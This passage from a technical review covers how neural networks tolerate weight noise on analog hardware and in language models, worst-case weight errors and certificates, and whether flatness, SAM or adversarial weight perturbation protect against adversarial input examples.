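Both studies got their best results by training with more disturbance than the network would face in use. Xiang and colleagues found that the best drop rate was always higher than the fault rate, although drop rates above 30 to 40% reduced accuracy even on fault-free hardware.

For random noise, the advantage of extra disturbance depends on how strong the noise in use is.

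| Noise in use | Best training noise | Gain over matched training noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 0.07 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

The strongest training noise Jacobson and colleagues tried was 0.08, so the best value for the last row may be higher. Training at 0.08 lowers accuracy by 2.3 points when the network is used without noise.

They explain the pattern with a bound on the loss on new data. If training noise of strength $\sigma$ is at least as strong as the noise in use, then with high probability

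$$\text{noisy loss on new data}\;\le\;\text{noisy loss on training data}+h\!\left(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. Stronger training noise raises the first term on the right and lowers the second, so the lowest total may come from more noise than the network will meet in use. The bound assumes that more noise means a higher loss, and because it is only an upper limit, it can't tell us the best strength. An experiment on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, supports the explanation, though. Matched noise generally gave the best noisy accuracy on the training images, but the strongest training noise gave the best accuracy on new images at every noise level.

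The exact shape of the noise matters less than its strength. When the weight errors during use followed a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a Gaussian, networks trained with Gaussian noise reached 68.0% at the highest noise level, and those trained with Laplace noise reached 68.3%.

Worst-case training would need a different rule. A worst-case mask that cuts 20% of the connections does more damage than a random mask of the same size, so training against it might prepare a network for random faults in more than 20% of them. Comparing how much the two kinds of mask change the output would be a better guide than comparing their drop ratios.

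### Language models

Weight errors can badly damage large models too. In a simulation by Karfakis and Gupta, the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 74.4% to 27.0% for Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Part of this drop comes from the chip rounding its outputs rather than from changes to the weights.

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) retrained smaller language models on billions of words of text with simulated hardware noise. Under analog noise, these models perform about as well as models with 4-bit weights do on digital hardware. Karfakis and Gupta come close to that performance without any retraining, as this comparison under the same simulated noise shows.

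| Model | Unmodified | Trained with noise | Rotated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

Their main step is to store a rotated version of each weight matrix and undo the rotation digitally. In exact arithmetic the layer computes the same function, but the rotation spreads its largest weights over many entries. This shrinks all the errors, because the largest weight sets their scale.

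The additive output-change penalty would be the same before and after this rotation, because rotating a noise vector doesn't change its length. Two networks can therefore have the same penalty but very different tolerance to hardware errors. The penalty could predict how a network will do on a particular chip only if the noise in the penalty were scaled like the chip's errors.

The way a language model generates text also affects how well it tolerates changes to its weights. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B, which writes one word-piece at a time, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in a masked text over several rounds. In tests partly run on a cluster of 16 analog chips, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while LLaDA's fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. A wrong word affects everything Llama writes after it, while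 LLaDA can leave uncertain words until it has more context. The two models' prompts contained different numbers of worked examples, but the diffusion model also lost less in pairs of small models with matched training.

Rahman and Qian found in *Attention Under Attack* that analog noise harms a language model most in the layers that compute attention's queries, keys and values, which determine how the model uses information from one word when processing another. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) leave the stored weights unchanged and train small additional matrices to compensate for the errors.

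### The worst change within the same limits

A network can have high average accuracy under random weight errors but fail badly under a particular combination of them. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) assumed a chip that checks and rewrites each weight until its error is at most 0.03. They then searched for the combination of errors within this limit that misclassified the most test images, using gradient descent on a smooth substitute for the number of correct answers.

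| Network and data | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random draws | Worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.1 | 97.3 | 7.4 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.2 | 25.3 | 0.0 |

A simple calculation shows why random draws miss these cases. Suppose a score depends equally on 11 million weights, and each weight's error is drawn independently and uniformly between −0.03 and 0.03. If every error has its maximum size and pushes the score the same way, the score changes by about 5,700 times the standard deviation of the change under random errors. The largest change in 100,000 random draws is usually between four and five standard deviations.

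Yan and colleagues then trained the networks with random weight errors, and separately with the worst errors their search could find on each minibatch. The second method, adversarial weight training, is the most similar in these studies to the output-change penalty, but it uses labels, limits the change to each weight separately, and computes the whole loss at the altered weights. The table shows the lowest accuracy the search found after each kind of training.

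| Network and data | Plain | Random errors | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.4 | 18.6 | 98.3 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

Training with random errors gives some protection against the worst case. It protects ConvNet a lot, but the deeper network far too little. Adversarial training is clearly better only on LeNet, the smallest network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it leads by 2 points, but results vary by 13 to 17 points between runs.

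Even these figures may be too high, because a search can miss the worst case. On the plainly trained ResNet-18, an older search method only brought accuracy down to 10%, while the new one brought it to zero. Adversarial training also uses the same search that later tests the network, so the network may partly learn to resist that search. Adversarial training does not always work on MNIST, either. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, a 2021 paper, reports robust accuracies of only 10 to 14% there for a simple form of adversarial weight training, about the same as guessing.

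Writing the weights more precisely is another option, but it is slow. To keep the worst-case loss within 5%, ResNet-18 needs an error limit of about 0.005 after plain training and 0.008 after adversarial training, both much stricter than the usual 0.03.

An attacker can aim for the worst-case weight change, but random device errors will practically never produce it. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend judging hardware by a percentile, such as the accuracy that 99% of chips exceed. They raise this accuracy by training with Gaussian noise whose values are capped at an upper limit. They also save time by checking only the weights whose errors would raise the loss most. Choosing the largest weights instead works poorly, which fits the earlier point that a weight's size is only a rough guide to the damage from changing it.

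### Certificates

A failed search doesn't prove that no damaging weight change exists, but a certificate does. It gives a limit within which no change to the weights can alter the prediction for a particular input. For a linear classifier, the tolerance worked out earlier, $|w\cdot x|/\|x\|$, is such a limit on the length of the noise. If each weight can instead move by at most $\epsilon$, the prediction is safe as long as

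$$\epsilon<\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\sum_i|x_i|}$$

With weights (1, 0) and the input (2, 1), the limit is 2/3.

Weng and colleagues extend this to networks of fully connected layers. They enclose each unit's output between two straight lines and carry these bounds forward to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the prediction cannot change. They then search for the largest $\epsilon$ that passes this test.

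The guarantee becomes very weak when the altered layer is far from the output, because the bounds loosen with every layer. In networks with ten layers, the certified limit was between 0.008 and 0.035 for the last layer, depending on the dataset, but only between 0.000002 and 0.000004 for the seventh. The attacks tested on the seventh layer changed its weights by 0.023 to 0.042, thousands of times more than the certified limit. Changes larger than the certified limit but smaller than a known attack may or may not be harmful, and this range is very wide for the earlier layers.

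Certificates still helped when weights were stored at low precision. Weng and colleagues used the certified limits to restrict how far rounding could move the weights, which improved an eight-layer network's accuracy on SVHN by around 10%. In a six-layer network, accuracy was 83.0% with the restriction set at the largest certified limit and fell to 76.1% when they allowed changes ten times as large.

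## Does stability to weight changes protect against altered inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Attackers usually use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find an alteration that raises the loss.

Training against weight changes gives some protection against very small alterations to inputs, but almost none against alterations of the size researchers normally test. The evidence again comes from SAM and related methods, because Zhang and Qi did not attack their networks' inputs.

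### Turning an input change into a weight change

Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Adding $r$ to the input adds $Wr$ to the layer's sums. A change to the weights can do exactly the same:

$$\Delta W=\frac{W r\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,x=Wx+Wr=W(x+r)$$

The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the prediction is the same. This weight change has length $\|Wr\|/\|x\|$, and no shorter change to $W$ has the same effect on $x$.

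If no weight change of length $\epsilon$ or less can alter the prediction for $x$, then no input change with $\|Wr\|\le\epsilon\|x\|$ can alter it either. When $W$ stretches inputs by a factor of at most $s$, this covers every input change with

$$\|r\|\le\frac{\epsilon\,\|x\|}{s}$$

With a weight radius of 0.1, an input of length 10 and a stretch of at most 5, input changes up to length 0.2 cannot alter the prediction. For a linear classifier, the same formula gives the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

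A length of 0.2 is small. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by 1/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a length of 0.22. A common test allows changes of up to 8/255 per value, which can produce a length of 1.74. In the example, covering changes of that length would require a weight radius of 0.87.

The derivation also requires a fully connected first layer. A convolutional layer, like the first layer of Zhang and Qi's network, applies the same filter at every position. A 3×3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, and one change to these weights would have to reproduce the effect of $r$ at all 1,024 positions, which is generally impossible.

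*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) gives a more general result for small changes. It matches an input change of length $\gamma$ with a weight change whose length is at most $\gamma$ times a ratio. This ratio is the outputs' greatest sensitivity to the input divided by their least sensitivity to the weights. The ratio can be large, and each input may need a different weight change.

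### Why a low penalty guarantees little

The argument above assumes that no weight change within the radius can alter the prediction for a particular image. A low output-change penalty is a much weaker condition, because it averages over images. Suppose the largest average divergence over a minibatch of 128 images is 0.01. A weight change that affected only one of them could cause a divergence of 1.28 on that image, and 0.53 was enough to turn "cat" into "dog" in the earlier example. The penalty does not limit the divergence for images outside the minibatch.

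An attacker can also choose a new alteration for every image, while the penalty uses one weight change for all of them. The weight change that has the same effect as $r$ on the input $x$ shifts the first-layer sums of another input $x'$ by $Wr$ times $x\cdot x'/\|x\|^2$. As with the sigmoid unit, this weight change has no effect on inputs at right angles to $x$, so it may hardly raise the average.

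Even the average may be too low, since a single power iteration can miss the worst direction. The penalty also uses no labels, so it can be low when predictions are stable but wrong.

DropConnect perturbations are even less like small input changes. Cutting all of a pixel's connections to a fully connected first layer has the same effect as setting that pixel to zero, so the closest input change is blacking out pixels. But Zhang and Qi's best setting doesn't cut any connections in the layer that receives the image.

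If the additive noise was applied to the images, the method would train against altered inputs directly, as VAT does. Any protection would then come from the input noise, not from stability to weight changes.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Many researchers have hoped that a flat loss around the trained weights would also make a network resistant to adversarial examples. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how much of this is true. They split the network into a feature extractor $\phi$ and the matrix $w$ that turns the features into class scores, which they call the penultimate layer. Their measure of sharpness for one input is

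$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. This is the trace penalty that Han and colleagues tried, written out for a single input, and a low value means a flat loss. The last factor depends only on confidence. Like the slope of the sigmoid unit, it is large near the decision boundary and shrinks as the network becomes more certain.

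To connect $\kappa$ to the input, Walter and colleagues assume that the feature extractor stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$. An input change of length $\delta$ then moves the features by at most $L\delta$. As in the first-layer argument, a change to $w$ can have the same effect as this change in the features. Its size relative to $w$ is at most $L\delta/R$, where $R$ is a lower limit on the length of the feature vector. Expanding the loss in this weight change gives

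$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\frac{L^2\kappa}{2R^2}\,\delta^2+\frac{k\,m\,L^6}{24R^3}\,\delta^3$$

for $k$ classes and $m$ features. The bound also assumes that the loss gradient for the example is zero. That is nearly true for a training image the network fits well, but not for a new image it gets wrong.

Flatness shrinks only the first term. Even with $\kappa=0$, the second term limits the radius within which the loss is sure to rise by no more than a tolerance $\tau$:

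$$\delta=\frac{R}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{k\,m}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 10 classes, 512 features, $R=1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, this radius is 0.078 if $L=1$ and 0.0008 if $L=10$. Real networks usually have a large $L$. The formula is too loose to certify them, but it shows that the protection is local because flatness at the original input no longer limits the loss beyond a certain distance.

The experiments used four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The researchers multiplied $w$ by a constant instead of retraining. A larger constant makes the network more confident and the loss flatter, but leaves the order of the class scores unchanged, apart from any effect of biases.

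They began with a weak attack that moved each image by at most 0.025 in 25 steps, which left ResNet-18 with 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. As they enlarged $w$, the rise in loss under this attack shrank towards zero. With $w$ multiplied by 50, the loss for one example image stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then rose sharply. This flat stretch was usually wider for images where the sharpness at the original image was lower, although the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100.

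A stronger attack, which changed each value by up to 8/255, pushed the inputs across the decision boundary. Sharpness rose until the inputs reached the boundary, then fell almost to zero, while the loss remained high. The adversarial examples were now in large flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley". Their formula explains the low sharpness, because $p_j(1-p_j)$ is small whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right. They found the same rise and fall in four earlier layers of one network, and in some attacks on the language models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco.

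Flatness can even make a network look robust when it isn't. The stronger attack reduced the original ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%. After the researchers multiplied $w$ by 100, the same attack left accuracy at 93%, as high as without an attack. But the scaled networks also misclassified every adversarial example made for the original. The vulnerabilities remained, but the gradient had become too small for the attack to find them.

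The output-change penalty has the same weakness. Doubling the sigmoid unit's weights cut the penalty about 35-fold without moving the boundary. A fair test of networks trained with the penalty should therefore include attacks that don't need the network's gradient, or adversarial examples made for another network.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, produced flat stretches about 20 times as wide. Yet the trace of the second derivatives was higher than after ordinary training (1.0 against 0.6), so by this measure the network that resisted attacks much better was slightly less flat.

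Low sharpness may still help detect adversarial images. In a preliminary test, a simple threshold on $\kappa$ distinguished adversarial images from original ones with 92% accuracy. The test did not include attackers who know about the threshold and could try to stop at a point where the sharpness looks normal.

### SAM under attack

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAM alone protects against altered inputs. This Zhang is not the one who developed WCP. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 variant. The attacks could change each image by a vector of length at most 32/255, or about 0.125.

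| Training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial training | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM greatly improves accuracy under attack and loses no accuracy on the original images, while adversarial training loses 5 to 12 points on the original images. The test used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, so the gain is less likely to come from the model's confidence alone.

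However, 0.125 is a very small change. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, using a 100-step gradient attack that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong class.

| Largest change per value | Plain | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 79.1 | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |
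| 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 78.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 61.6 |

SAM's advantage over plain training is 12.6 points at an input perturbation size of 1/255, but it disappears by 5/255. At the usual test size of 8/255, a network trained with SAM is as defenceless as one trained without it.

The two groups disagree about why SAM helps. Zhang and colleagues argue that it makes the network rely more on robust features, meaning patterns that a small input change cannot reverse. They prove this for a linear classifier with one robust feature and many fragile ones, but the predicted effect is tiny. If the fragile features have an average value of 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 doubles the relative weight on the robust feature, while SAM with the same radius raises it by about 0.7%.

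Crawford and colleagues instead distinguish between two kinds of adversarial example. Some exploit fragile patterns that help to predict the class, so they also fool other networks trained on the same data. Others exploit quirks of a single trained network. To tell them apart, the researchers trained four more networks from different starting weights and measured how far each adversarial example moved their predictions. At 1/255, 51% of the successful attacks on the plain network hardly affected the other four, compared with 9% for SAM.

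They also found that the smallest input change that exploits the shared patterns had an average length of 0.38 for both plain training and SAM, and 1.61 for adversarial training. So SAM seems to remove many of a network's quirks but leave it as dependent on fragile patterns as plain training does, which explains why SAM's advantage disappears under larger attacks. I find this more convincing than the robust-feature explanation. The output-change penalty might also remove quirks, since a quirk that depends on one network's exact weights should be sensitive to changes in them, but this is untested.

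Inputs can also change without an attacker. On images with moderate fog, snow, noise and similar corruption, Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 34.9% for plain training, 32.6% for SAM, 36.7% for adaptive SAM and 15.7% for adversarial training at 8/255. All four figures are strangely low for networks that classify 84 to 95% of the original images correctly, so I wouldn't rely on this comparison.

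### Weight changes during adversarial training

Weight perturbation is more useful as an addition to adversarial training. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, wanted to reduce overfitting, which is severe in adversarial training. Their ResNet-18 reached 84% accuracy on attacked training images but only 43% on attacked test images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) disturbs the inputs and the weights together:

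$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}E_{\theta+v}(x',y)\Big]$$

Here $v_l$ is the change to the weights $\theta_l$ of layer $l$. On each minibatch, training first finds a damaging alteration for every image, then finds one weight change that raises the combined loss on the altered images. It then updates the weights as SAM does. In the main experiments, the norm of each layer's weight change is at most 0.5% of the norm of that layer's weights. Finding the weight change adds about 8% to the training time.

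The gains are consistent but modest. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training from 52.6% to 54.0%. It raised the accuracy of TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises the KL divergence between predictions for the original and altered image, from 53.1% to 56.2%. Most of the protection therefore comes from training on altered inputs. SAM alone gave an accuracy below 1% at this attack size, although on a different network and under a different attack.

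Random weight noise did not work as a substitute. It had no visible effect on flatness until its norm reached about 60% of the weights' norm, and at that strength it made training so difficult that accuracy under attack began to fall. For ordinary accuracy, by contrast, large random noise sometimes matched SAM.

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind AWP to the pruning of networks that must resist attacks. The method disturbs the scores that decide which weights to keep, then uses AWP while retraining the remaining weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 80 to 99% of the weights removed, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

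In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) examined whether flatness explains gains like these. They measured how much the loss on adversarial examples rises when the weights change, either at random or in the worst direction they could find. Across many kinds of adversarial training, networks with a flatter adversarial loss were generally more robust on new images. The relationship was stronger when flatness was measured with random weight changes than with worst-case ones. AWP still needed early stopping to avoid overfitting, and its loss still rose steeply in the worst weight directions.

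A flat adversarial loss does not by itself make a network robust to altered inputs. Wu and colleagues got their flattest loss by stopping ordinary adversarial training early, but that network was not the most robust, because it had not yet learned to resist attacks on the training images.

The flatness of the loss on unaltered images is even less informative. Stutz and colleagues warn that it cannot be expected to track robustness to attacks, and they found no correlation between robustness and the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Rescaling one network moved that eigenvalue from 1,990 down to 505 or up to 7,936 without changing the network's robustness. The additive output-change penalty is also roughly proportional to a largest eigenvalue computed on unaltered images, so a low penalty is poor evidence that a network will withstand an attack on its inputs.
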